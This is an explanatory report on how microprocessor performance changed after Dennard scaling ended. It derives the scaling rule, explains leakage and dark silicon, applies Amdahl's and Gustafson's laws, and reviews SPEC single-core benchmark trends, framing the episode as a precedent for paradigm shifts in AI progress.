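# Microprocessor performance after the end of Dennard scaling as a precedent for AI progress

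## How Dennard scaling worked, why it ended and what replaced it

Dennard scaling is the rule that reducing a transistor's size and voltage together keeps power per unit of chip area constant, so smaller transistors can also switch faster. It helped chipmakers speed up ordinary programs with every new generation of processor for about thirty years, until it stopped working in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers then turned to chips with several processor cores and chips designed for narrower kinds of computation, and programmers rewrote software to suit both. The episode is a well-documented case for studying whether total progress stays smooth when one source of it runs out and others take over.

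The same question now arises about AI. For years developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from very large datasets. After reports that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, developers put more effort into other methods. One is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a model to reach correct answers through long chains of intermediate steps. Another is to use more inference compute, the computation needed to run a trained model, including the steps it works through before answering.

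A paradigm handoff happens when one main source of improvement slows and another takes over. Microprocessors went through one about twenty years ago, and a single formula describes most of the physics behind it.

### The parts of a processor

A transistor is a switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can pass between two others. Circuits of many transistors make up a core, the part of a processor that carries out instructions. An instruction is an elementary operation, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory, and a program is a sequence of instructions. A clock signal synchronizes the circuits. Clock speed, or frequency, is the number of clock cycles per second, so a 3 GHz core goes through three billion cycles a second.

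The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) traces the raw speed of a core to three quantities: the number of instructions in the program, the average number of instructions the core completes per cycle, and the clock speed. Running time follows from them:

time = instructions ÷ (instructions per cycle × cycles per second)

A program of six billion instructions takes two seconds on a 3 GHz core that completes one instruction per cycle. Designers can try to complete more per cycle by having the core work on several independent instructions at once, but the gains are hard to get. The National Research Council gives a peak of four instructions per cycle for the Intel Pentium and six for IBM's Power 7, but an average of slightly more than one on many programs. A faster clock speeds up most existing programs without changes to their code, except when they are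 waiting for memory.

Single-thread performance is how fast one core runs one sequence of instructions. A multicore processor runs separate sequences on several cores at the same time, but this doesn't speed up a program written as one sequence.

People often treat Moore's law and Dennard scaling as one thing because they held together for so long. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore proposed a doubling every year in 1965 and revised the rate in 1975 (Ghose, 2024, *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures*). Moore's law covers only the number of transistors. How fast they run, and whether the chip can run all of them without overheating, depend on Dennard scaling.

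### Deriving the rule

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how the type of transistor that processors now use behaves when all its dimensions shrink in proportion. The starting point is the power that a transistor consumes in switching:

P = C·V²·f

C is capacitance, the charge the circuit must move per volt. V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Each switch uses energy in proportion to C·V², so power is proportional to C·V²·f. Most transistors do not switch in every cycle, but the share that do is a constant factor, so it cancels in the comparison.

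Now divide every length and the voltage by a factor k. In practice k has been about 1.4 per generation.

- Capacitance falls to C/k. The surface that holds the charge shrinks by k², but the insulating layer under the gate also gets thinner by k, and a thinner layer holds more charge.
- Voltage falls to V/k, so V² falls by k².
- Frequency can rise to k·f. The transistor has k² less charge to move and k times less current to move it with, so it switches in 1/k of the time.

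The new power per transistor is therefore

(C/k) · (V/k)² · (k·f) = C·V²·f / k²

The same shrinkage fits k² as many transistors into each square millimeter. Power per transistor falls by the same factor, so power per unit of area stays constant. An appendix to the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) sets out this multiplication term by term. With k at 1.4, a new generation fits twice as many transistors into the same area, each about 40 percent faster, and produces the same amount of heat.

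If the voltage stays fixed while frequency still rises by a factor of k, each transistor uses as much power as before, so doubling the number of transistors per unit of area doubles the power density. If designers also hold the frequency constant, power density still grows by a factor of k.

| Change per generation (k = 1.4) | Voltage shrinks | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock constant |
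|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Power per unit area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Three decades later, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) projected in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that if scaling continued at a constant supply voltage, power density would rise fourfold in two generations. This matches the doubling per generation in the middle column.

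A chip already at its heat limit cannot accept either increase. It can run half its transistors at the higher clock speed, or about 70 percent of them at the old one. Both choices give about 1.4 times the previous generation's switching capacity, compared with k³, or 2.7 times, under full Dennard scaling. At two years per generation, annual growth falls from about 65 percent to about 18 percent. These are theoretical rates for raw switching at constant power, and real performance can grow faster or slower depending on chip design. By this calculation, though, growth should slow from the same starting level, without a sudden jump or drop.

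Transistor counts kept rising after voltage stopped falling, because designers limited clock speeds and left parts of the chip idle at any given moment, a practice known as "dark silicon" (González, *Trends in Processor Architecture*, 2018). The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that the transistor count could not have kept doubling for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would eventually have melted. That is right only for chips whose transistors all run at full speed.

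### Why voltage stopped falling

The formula covers only the power used in switching, but some current always leaks through a transistor even when it is off. Electrons have to cross an energy barrier to get from one side of the transistor to the other. At any temperature above absolute zero their energies vary, so a few have enough to cross when the transistor is off. The threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, corresponds to the height of this barrier.

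Designers cannot lower the supply voltage for long without lowering the threshold voltage too, because a transistor switches more slowly as the difference between the two shrinks. But leakage grows exponentially as the threshold drops. In an ideal transistor, leakage multiplies by e, about 2.7, each time the threshold falls by kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant (not the scaling factor), T is temperature and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, so a tenfold increase in leakage takes a reduction of 60 millivolts. In working chips it takes a larger reduction, about 100 millivolts according to the National Research Council, because real gates control the barrier imperfectly and the chips run hot.

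Threshold voltages were originally near 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 182 millivolts gave the best trade-off between speed and energy for a circuit of that time with a 1-volt supply. Leakage grows tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold drops, so lowering it from 800 to 182 millivolts multiplies leakage by more than a million.

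Shrinking a transistor does not change its temperature, so the thermal voltage, kT/q, stays the same while everything else gets smaller. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Dennard had noted this limit in 1974. It had little effect for a long time because early reductions in threshold voltage multiplied leakage current by ten but still left it negligible. By the time of the later reductions, leakage was already a noticeable part of power consumption, so multiplying it further mattered.

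Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or node, after a nominal feature size in nanometers. Supply voltage began to fall more slowly at the 180-nanometer node in high-performance processors and at the 130-nanometer node in other chips. By the 90-nanometer node, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage at high temperature was a significant part of total power. Dennard and colleagues concluded in 2006 that the threshold voltage had reached its optimum for that supply voltage, and that lowering both again would have raised total power for the same performance. At the optimum, leakage is roughly 30 percent of switching power, so high leakage in chips of this period was more a deliberate choice than a manufacturing fault.

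The insulator under the gate had also become so thin that electrons tunneled through it. According to the 2006 paper, it would get no thinner unless new insulating materials succeeded. Cooling the chip well below room temperature would have reduced leakage, but the National Research Council judged that the cost and power use of refrigeration usually outweigh the gain, especially for machines in homes and offices.

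### The power budget was already spent

The stall in voltage did more harm because processors were already running hot. Ghose gives the example of Intel's high-end processors, which went from 3.5 watts for a 486 in 1989 to 34.5 watts for a Pentium III in 1999. González puts the increase in power at about a hundredfold over the 1980s and 1990s. According to the National Research Council, air cooling stops being practical at about 130 watts.

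Under Dennard's rule, the power of a chip of constant size should have stayed flat. It did not, partly because voltage fell more slowly than the rule required. Manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts through four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, so that new chips would work in existing systems. They could do this because they were also moving to CMOS, a circuit style that draws almost no current except when switching, which cut a processor's power about tenfold.

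How far voltage departed from the rule afterward depends on the period. Horowitz and colleagues found that from 1994 it fell roughly in proportion to feature size, as Dennard had prescribed. The longer-run figures show a slower decline. González gives 15 percent per generation, half of the prescribed 30, and Dennard's 2006 paper reports that voltage followed the square root of transistor length over many generations, which works out to 16 percent. These figures include the years at 5 volts, which probably explain most of the difference from the period after 1994.

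The other reason was that clock frequency roughly doubled with each generation, where faster transistors alone would have given 1.4 times. Designers got the rest largely through deeper pipelining. A pipelined core handles instructions in stages, like an assembly line, and dividing the work into more, shorter stages allows a faster clock. The National Research Council reports that the length of a clock cycle, measured in delays of one basic circuit, fell from 60–90 at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 in 2003 and 2004. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density rose thirtyfold over the period of falling voltage, and they attribute the rise in power mainly to such performance optimizations.

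This kind of speed took a lot of energy. According to the National Research Council, the Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the 486 but used 23 times as much power, after adjusting for better manufacturing, so each instruction took about four times the energy. Other ways of speeding up a single core were also producing smaller gains. By Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb at Intel, doubling the transistors in a core raised its performance by only 40 to 50 percent.

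Some of the performance growth before Dennard scaling ended came from using up spare cooling capacity and from raising clock speeds by doing less work in each cycle. Neither could have continued much longer, even if voltage had kept falling as Dennard scaling required. This complicates comparisons with later years, because the earlier trend was faster than Dennard scaling alone could have supported.

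### From faster clocks to more cores and specialized chips

Intel designed the Pentium 4, introduced in 2000, for high clock speeds. Its last versions had 31 pipeline stages and reached 3.8 GHz. A Stanford group had already argued in 1996 for putting several simpler cores on one chip instead, and IBM's POWER4 of 2001 had two cores at 1.1 GHz. Neither had much effect on desktop computers while single cores were still getting faster at their usual pace.

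Intel planned to follow the Pentium 4 with a processor code-named Tejas and a related server chip, Jayhawk. It canceled both in May 2004. Intel spokesman Bill Kircos told eWeek that faster progress on dual-core processors had made the two chips unnecessary. He also denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties were the reason, according to IT World Canada.

Trade journalists mostly blamed heat for the cancellation of Intel's Tejas chip. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked it to trouble with high-frequency chips at the 90-nanometer node and to their power consumption. CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* mentioned a reported draw of around 100 watts. MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004) quoted John Markoff of *The New York Times*, who reported that Intel had publicly acknowledged a "thermal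 wall" and was disbanding one of its most advanced design groups.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chip can be ready for production and still be a worse product than two cooler cores, and this one was worse because of its power consumption.

The schedule matters more for judging how smooth the transition was. R&D World reported that Intel brought forward its dual-core designs, which were already in preparation, by 12 to 18 months. Intel's product plans changed sharply in May 2004, but computer buyers would have seen one kind of new processor follow another about a year later.

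Intel and AMD both began selling dual-core desktop processors in 2005. Intel's Core 2 Duo followed in 2006, with a design derived from its laptop chips. It had 14 pipeline stages, and the first desktop models ran at no more than 2.67 GHz, about 30 percent below the fastest Pentium 4. The lower clock speeds were meant to save power. A slower core can run at a lower voltage and uses less energy per operation, so two cores at half speed can do the work of one at full speed with less power, provided that the work can be divided between them. Ghose cautions that deep pipelines and high clock speeds returned in later multicore chips once better manufacturing made them practical.

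The next step was accelerators, which are chips built for a narrower class of computations than a general processor. The most important early example was the graphics processing unit (GPU), whose many small arithmetic units originally drew images. General-purpose computing on GPUs spread from about 2007, when Nvidia released its CUDA programming system. Chips specifically for machine learning followed in the mid-2010s, including the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google began using in its data centers in 2015.

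The advantages of specialized hardware were known before that. In a comparison of older chips from similar manufacturing generations, the National Research Council found application-specific designs roughly a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors. But designing such a chip typically cost $20 million to $50 million, and few applications had a market large enough to recover that cost. As long as general-purpose processors improved quickly, waiting for the next one was often cheaper.

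### Why the dates differ

Published dates for the end of Dennard scaling range from 2004 to 2012, largely because writers have tracked different things. The 2004 date marks the cancellation of Tejas and the end of the race for clock speed. Dates from 2005 to 2007 fit the period when clock speeds had visibly leveled off and multicore chips were taking over the market. The latest dates come from plots of power per square millimeter, which show Dennard scaling slowing markedly in 2007 and almost stopping by 2012. The date based on voltage is earlier than any of these, because the 180- and 130-nanometer nodes went into production around 1999 and 2001.

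Dennard scaling failed gradually, over several generations of chips, so no single year is the correct end date. Anyone who tests for a break in performance at a fixed date should check that the result still holds when the date is moved by a few years.

### Slope changes and jumps

Whether computing performance improved smoothly through these changes depends on the measure. Aggregate performance, the combined result of all sources of improvement, can be measured per chip, per dollar, per watt or in total, and these measures can move differently. For example, a company that buys twice as many identical chips doubles its total computing performance without raising performance per chip.

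A slope change is a lasting change in a trend's growth rate, without a sudden step in its level. Even if no single year looks dramatic, the effect can be very large over time. If growth drops from 50 percent a year to 20 percent, performance after ten years is about a ninth of what the old trend would have given.

A jump is a sudden rise in level. Its size is the number of years that the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same rise:

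years = ln(multiple) / ln(1 + annual growth)

Suppose a new chip runs a task ten times as fast as its predecessor, and speed on that task had been growing by 50 percent a year. The jump is ln(10)/ln(1.5), or 5.7 years of progress, where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.5 is one plus the growth rate of 0.5. If speed had been growing by only 20 percent a year, the same chip would represent a jump of 12.6 years.

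## Theory: how much extra cores can make up for slower clocks

Extra cores, unlike a faster clock, speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time, so their value depends on how much of the program has to run in sequence.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is the formula showing that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits its total speedup. If s is the serial share of the running time on one core, and N is the number of cores, the speedup is

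S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

The serial part of a program takes as long as before, and the rest divides evenly among the cores. With 1 percent serial work, a program runs about 39 times as fast on 64 cores as on one, since 1/(0.01 + 0.99/64) is about 39. With 5 percent serial work, it runs about 15 times as fast. Even with unlimited cores, the speedup could not exceed 100 times in the first case or 20 times in the second. A published figure for the first case on 64 cores is about 35, but the formula gives that only if the serial share is 1.3 percent.

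Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made the argument without an equation while defending single processors against proposals to connect many of them. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed were for managing data, and that this work appeared to be sequential. A dedicated machine might halve that share but probably could not cut it to a third of its size, so parallel hardware could raise total speed by at most five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much.

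If a fraction s of a program must run serially, half of a chip's capacity goes to waste once the number of cores reaches 1 + 1/s. In an example from Borkar's *Thousand Core Chips*, a program with 6.7 percent serial code runs only eight times as fast on 16 cores as on one.

The formula also shows when several slow cores can replace a fast one. If each new core runs at a fraction v of the old core's speed, the new chip runs the program at v × S times the old speed. Two cores that are each 30 percent slower run any program with less than 40 percent serial work faster than the old core did. Four half-speed cores are faster if the serial share is below a third. If the serial share is half or more, no number of half-speed cores can beat the old one.

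Real programs can speed up less or more than the formula predicts. Cores that update the same data have to wait for each other, and the waiting grows with the number of cores. In a hypothetical but typical example from Ghose, a program with 1 percent serial work runs on a 32-core machine and slows down when the programmer divides it among more than 24 cores. A core can also fetch data that another core needs next, which sometimes produces a speedup greater than the number of cores.

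### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law applies to a problem of fixed size. John Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that hardly anyone outside academic research uses a bigger machine to solve the same problem. People refine the grid of a simulation or add time steps until the program again takes as long as they are willing to wait. He therefore held the running time constant and let the problem grow:

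S = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

Here s′ is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine. With 64 cores and a serial share of 5 percent, the speedup is 61, compared with 15 under Amdahl's law.

Gustafson had measurements from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Simulations of beam stress, surface waves and unstable fluid flow ran 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 times as fast as they would have on one processor. He put their serial shares at 0.4 to 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200 times.

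Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws are consistent. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson measured the serial share on the parallel run, while Amdahl measured it on a single processor. Suppose a 64-core machine runs a program for one minute, of which three seconds, or 5 percent, are serial. One core would need about 61 minutes for the same enlarged problem, so the speedup is about 61. The same three seconds are only 0.08 percent of the single-core time, and Amdahl's formula with that share also gives a speedup of about 61. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (Lu, 2026) derives the general conversion between the two shares.

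The disagreement is about whether a larger problem is worth solving. Gustafson's formula counts all the extra work as a gain, but some of it may have little value. Lu's example is the standard method of drawing three-dimensional scenes, which is highly parallel. Once the resolution is fixed, however, more computation does little to improve the image.

Loading a web page fits Amdahl's law. The page stays the same size, the user wants it sooner, and many steps depend on earlier ones. The law limits the company serving the page less, because its computers can handle many users' requests independently.

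A weather model is closer to Gustafson's case. The forecast has a deadline, and meteorologists can use a bigger machine to run a finer grid. But resolution improves by less than the speedup. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many points, and the time step usually has to halve too, so the work grows sixteenfold. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) says that in many scientific problems the work grows faster than the problem size.

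Training a neural network also fits Gustafson's law better than Amdahl's. Developers with more chips usually train a larger model or use more data, instead of repeating the same training run in less time. Lu treats pretraining, later training and inference as workloads in which more computation keeps improving the result. Training is still partly sequential, because each update to the model starts from the previous one. Generating a single long answer is closer to Amdahl's case, since a language model normally produces text piece by piece.

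### A few large cores or many small ones

Designers can also use more transistors to make each core faster. By Pollack's rule, a core's speed rises with about the square root of its transistor count, so doubling the speed takes four times as many transistors. Fred Pollack of Intel based the rule on comparisons between new processors and their predecessors made with the same manufacturing technology. Gelsinger (2001) used the rule in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* to argue for putting several processors on one chip, mainly in servers, where separate transactions can run at the same time.

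Borkar, also at Intel, estimated that adding a second small core could raise performance by 70 to 80 percent, compared with 40 percent from doubling the size of the first. He compared three chip designs with the same total number of logic transistors, cache (fast memory on the chip) and power limit. The table shows the speed of each design under Pollack's rule and Amdahl's law, with the speed of one large core set to 1.

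| Chip | Speed of one core | All cores on separate tasks | One program, 1% serial | One program, 5% serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 large cores | 1 | 12 | 11 | 7.7 |
| 48 medium cores | 0.5 | 24 | 16 | 7.2 |
| 144 small cores | 0.29 | 42 | 17 | 5.1 |

No design is best for every program. The small cores do best on many separate tasks and worst on a single program with 5 percent serial work.

Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, turned this trade-off into a general model. A chip has room for n basic cores, and the designer can combine the resources of r of them into one core with √r times the speed. If all the cores are the same size, the speedup over one basic core is

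S = 1 / (s/√r + (1 − s) × √r/n)

Larger cores run the serial part of a program faster but leave less total capacity for the parallel part. If 10 percent of the work is serial and a chip has the resources for 64 basic cores, building all 64 gives a speedup of 8.8, while building nine larger cores, each using the resources of about seven basic ones, gives 13.3.

A mixed chip can do better. It has one large core for serial work and n − r basic cores, and all of them share the parallel work:

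S = 1 / (s/√r + (1 − s)/(√r + n − r))

Hill and Marty also considered a chip whose cores merge for serial work and separate again for parallel work. They calculated these upper limits for a program with 1 percent serial work:

| Chip resources (n) | Basic cores only | Equal cores of the best size | One large core, many basic ones | Cores that merge and separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39 | 39 | 49 | under 60 |
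| 256 | 72 | 80 | 166 | under 223 |
| 1,024 | 91 | 161 | 531 | under 782 |

In the column for equal cores, quadrupling the chip's resources from 256 to 1,024 only doubles the speed. In the formula, the best speedup grows with the square root of n once larger cores are worthwhile. Pollack's rule gives the same poor return for a single core. Hill and Marty therefore urged researchers to keep looking for ways to speed up sequential work, even ones that use a lot of the chip's resources, because the rest of the chip sits idle while one core does that work.

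The model omits the overhead of communication and scheduling, and it divides software into perfectly serial and perfectly parallel parts. Sun and Chen (2010), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's law in the multicore era*, called the model's outlook pessimistic and attributed this to its fixed problem size, which is essentially Gustafson's objection.

The model was too optimistic in another respect. Hill and Marty (2017), in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, admitted that they had underestimated the consequences of the end of Dennard scaling. Intel's server processors had gone from two cores to 28 in about a decade, less than Moore's law would have allowed, and Apple's MacBook Pro had gone from two in 2006 to only four in 2017. Hill and Marty attributed this slow growth partly to power, because repeatedly doubling power consumption would be uneconomical for any kind of computer.

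### Dark and dim silicon

In MIRI's *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), the computer scientist Hadi Esmaeilzadeh defined dark silicon as the fraction of a chip that has to stay off at all times because of power limits. It appears when power per transistor falls more slowly than density rises. At a fixed voltage and clock speed, the share of a chip that can run within its heat limit falls to about 70 percent after one generation, half after two, and a quarter after four.

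Instead of switching cores off, engineers can run them at lower speed and voltage, which they call "dim silicon." Borkar calculated that a core at half its normal clock speed and 70 percent of its voltage uses about a quarter of the power. Four such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and can do twice as much parallel work. González notes that some multicore chips cannot raise their voltage as high with all cores active as with only one.

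Forecasts of how much of a chip would go dark therefore depended on how far designers could dim it instead. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) predicted that power limits would soon black out 99 percent of the chip. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) had already argued that designers did not have to accept dark silicon. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) reported that dimming was common in multicore processors. Other responses included making smaller chips and filling the spare area with specialized circuits that stay off until a program needs them.

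### The 2011 projections

Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues made the best-known forecast in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011). They started from a 45-nanometer Intel Nehalem chip with four cores and kept the total power and area for cores fixed at 125 watts and 111 square millimeters. They used data on real processors to estimate how much power and area a core of a given speed required, then searched for the best number and arrangement of cores at each later node, down to 8 nanometers.

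The study tested the designs on models of 12 programs from PARSEC, a benchmark suite of parallel software. Between 75 and 99.99 percent of each program's work could run in parallel. The study used two scenarios for how transistors would improve, one from the semiconductor industry's roadmap and a more conservative one.

| Change from 45 to 8 nm | Industry roadmap (by 2024) | Conservative (by 2018) |
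|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | × 3.85 | × 1.34 |
| Power for the same core | × 0.12 | × 0.22 |
| Best average speedup | × 7.9 | × 3.7 |
| Annual growth | 16% | 14% |

Doubling performance with each of the five generations would have given a 32-fold speedup. The abstract calls the shortfall a "nearly 24-fold gap," but 24 is the difference between 32 and 7.9, and their ratio is about four. Under the roadmap scenario, 21 percent of the chip would be dark at 22 nanometers and more than half at 8 nanometers. The best processor-like designs typically had fewer than 64 cores.

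Limited power was only part of the reason. When the researchers gave the chips practically unlimited power, eight of the 12 programs still sped up by no more than a factor of ten. When they instead raised the parallel share to 99 percent and kept the power limit, most programs sped up by a factor of only about 15. The area they counted as "dark" therefore included space for cores that the chip could have powered but the program could not have used. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) criticized the study for confusing the physical limit with Amdahl's law. The criticism is fair for the headline percentages, but the study did test the two limits separately.

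### How the chips turned out

Chips never reached the clock speeds in the roadmap's scenario, in which a 3.06 GHz Core 2 Duo would have reached 11.78 GHz at 8 nanometers. *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy 2019) describes a 14-nanometer, 24-core Intel server chip that ran at 3.4 GHz with one core active and 2.2 GHz with all of them active.

The conservative scenario was much more accurate. The original Nehalem chip had four cores at 3.2 GHz and a 130-watt limit, and the 24-core chip had a 165-watt limit. Multiplying cores by clock speed and dividing by power gives a 3.25-fold improvement. At 16 nanometers, the study's nearest node, its conservative assumptions imply a 3.2-fold improvement and the roadmap implies 8.4-fold. This check is rough because it compares chips for different markets and leaves out changes in the work done per cycle.

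The same Intel chip shows why dark silicon was less visible than the forecasts suggested. By Hennessy's figures, running all 24 cores at 3.4 GHz would have taken 255 watts. At 165 watts, Intel could have run about 16 cores at that speed and left eight off, but it ran all 24 more slowly. For a hypothetical 64-core chip at 7 nanometers, Hennessy estimated that 46 cores could be active at 180 watts and 56 at 220 watts. That leaves 13 to 28 percent of the cores off, well below the 2011 figure of more than half, though with a larger power budget. Power limits remained, and *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) still gives dark silicon as a reason to build specialized hardware.

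The projections are least useful for GPUs. On the PARSEC programs, the projected speedup for the best GPU-like designs was only 2.7 times by 2024, even in the roadmap scenario. But when Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied their method to ray tracing, a highly parallel graphics task, the best chip had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent of it was dark. Their forecast of slow growth covered general-purpose programs on a chip of fixed size and power, and set no comparable limit for chips built around highly parallel work.

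### The expected shape of progress

For a program that runs on one core, the theory implies that performance grows more slowly. The program still gains from improvements to the core, but no longer from large increases in clock speed. Its performance could also take a small, one-time drop if designers lowered the clock speed to make room for more cores and did not make up for it with more work per cycle. Hill and Marty estimated in 2017 that cores were about 20 times slower than they would have been if their speed had doubled every 18 months since 2003.

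Parallel programs continue to speed up, at rates that depend on the share of their work that must run serially. The table shows the annual growth in their speed if the number of cores doubles every two years and the speed of each core stays the same.

| Program | From 1 to 4 cores | From 16 to 64 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely serial | 0% | 0% |
| 20% serial | 26% | 4% |
| 5% serial | 37% | 14% |
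| 1% serial | 40% | 30% |
| Problem grows with the machine, 5% serial | 40% | 41% |

When the problem size is fixed, performance growth gradually slows as the serial part takes up more of the remaining run time. Only programs whose problems grow with the machine keep improving at the same rate. Many kinds of software could therefore improve quickly in the early years of multicore chips, with differences in their growth rates becoming clear only later. Core counts in laptops rose much more slowly than the table assumes, so even well-written parallel programs gained less there.

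The speed gap between serial and parallel programs widens steadily as hardware gradually improves, but a particular program can cross it suddenly. If programmers rewrite a serial program for a 64-core chip and only 5 percent of the work remains serial, the program becomes 15 times as fast. If its speed had been growing by 20 percent a year, the same gain would have taken 15 years.

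## Benchmark records of single processor cores

The longest record for testing the predicted slowdown in single-thread performance comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC). SPEC is a non-profit organization of computer makers, software companies and universities that has issued processor benchmarks since 1989.

### What a SPEC score measures

SPEC's integer benchmark is a set of real programs, such as compilers, file compressors and chess engines, that do little arithmetic with fractions. For each program, testers divide the running time on a fixed reference machine by the running time on the machine being tested. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. In an example from SPEC's guide to its 2026 suite, a program that plays Othello takes 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 on a newer one, for a ratio of 12.7.

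SPEC distributes the programs as source code, which testers compile into instructions for a particular processor. The score therefore depends on the compiler, as well as on the core and the memory system. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012) found in *CPU DB* that better compilation alone raised scores on one program, Libquantum, 18-fold on the same Intel design. In a suite of twelve programs, that would raise the overall score by 27 percent.

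Compilers can also use other cores through a setting called automatic parallelization, which finds loops whose iterations don't depend on one another and divides them among the cores. The resulting score looks like single-thread performance but includes some of the gain from multicore chips. SPEC permits this if testers disclose it, and by 2012 the setting was so common that excluding every affected result would have removed all of Intel's Core i3, i5 and i7 processors from the data.

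The 2026 suite's "speed" scores can mislead in a similar way, because testers may spread each program over as many threads (separate instruction sequences) as they like. The speed result that SPEC (2026) published for Apple's M5 Pro used 18 threads. In SPEC's list of speed results, a server with two chips and 768 threads scored only 13 percent higher than a server with one of the same chips and 384 threads. The right figure for one core comes from the "rate" suite, which normally measures how much work a machine does when it runs many copies of a program at once. Each copy has a single thread, so a run with one copy measures one core.

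### Linking one version to the next

SPEC has replaced the suite several times since 1989, and each replacement changes every machine's score. Researchers join the versions by using machines with results on both. Danowitz and colleagues took the geometric mean of the ratios between old and new scores. Derek Jones, in Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025), instead fitted a curve to 780 systems with scores on both the 2006 and 2017 suites:

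2017 score = 0.15 × (2006 score)^0.94

Because the exponent is below one, a hundredfold rise on the 2006 suite corresponds to only a 76-fold rise on the 2017 suite. Converting scores with a single fixed ratio would give a hundredfold rise on both, so the choice of method can change the estimated growth rate over several decades.

SPEC offers no formula for converting 2017 scores into 2026 scores and warns that the two are far from perfectly correlated. From August 2026, its rules required anyone submitting 2017 results to submit results from the new suite as well, which should give researchers paired scores to compare.

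### Growth was slowing before 2004

Single-thread performance is usually said to have grown by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004. The National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011) gives that figure, and *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), a chapter of Hennessy and Patterson's standard textbook on computer design, puts growth from 1986 to 2003 at 52 percent a year.

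*An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (Ekman, Warg and Nilsson, 2004) analyzed published SPEC integer results and found that performance grew by more than 50 percent a year only from 1985 to 1996. From 1996 to 2004 it grew by 41 percent a year, with signs that growth was continuing to slow. Over the same years clock frequency rose by 29 percent a year, of which faster transistors accounted for 20 percent and longer pipelines for most of the rest. The remaining performance growth, about 9 percent a year (1.41/1.29), came from completing more work per cycle, including the effects of better compilers and memory.

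Hennessy and Patterson's own textbook data support Ekman and colleagues. Relative to a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, the fastest machines scored 5 in 1986, 481 in 1996 and 6,043 in 2003. Growth did average 52 percent a year over the 17 years, but it was about 58 percent a year in the first ten and 44 percent in the last seven. A single trend line hides this slowdown, which began while clock speeds were still rising quickly.

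### How far performance fell behind after 2004

Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, made the most careful attempt to remove the effect of automatic parallelization from the scores. He collected 5,052 SPEC results for 715 processor models, covering 17 years and three versions of the suite. He identified the six programs that seemed to gain most from parallelization and recalculated the scores without them. Including them would have raised most scores on the 2006 suite, by up to 25 percent, but he found little difference in the trend.

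Preshing drew his trend line by eye through the points for mainstream processors (Pentium, PowerPC, Athlon and Core). It rises 28-fold from 1996 to 2004, or 52 percent a year, and 4.6-fold in the next eight years, or 21 percent a year. Had the earlier trend continued, mainstream processors in 2012 would have been about six times as fast as they were (28 ÷ 4.6). The eight years after 2004 brought as much progress as 3.7 years at the earlier rate. On SPEC's floating-point benchmark, which covers scientific and graphics programs, growth fell from 64 percent a year to the same 21 percent.

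The later gain came entirely from doing more work per clock cycle. A 3.2 GHz Pentium 4 from February 2004 scored 8.1 on Preshing's scale, and a 2.9 GHz Pentium G850 from June 2011 scored 31.7. The newer chip was 3.9 times as fast despite its slower clock because it did 4.3 times as much work per cycle.

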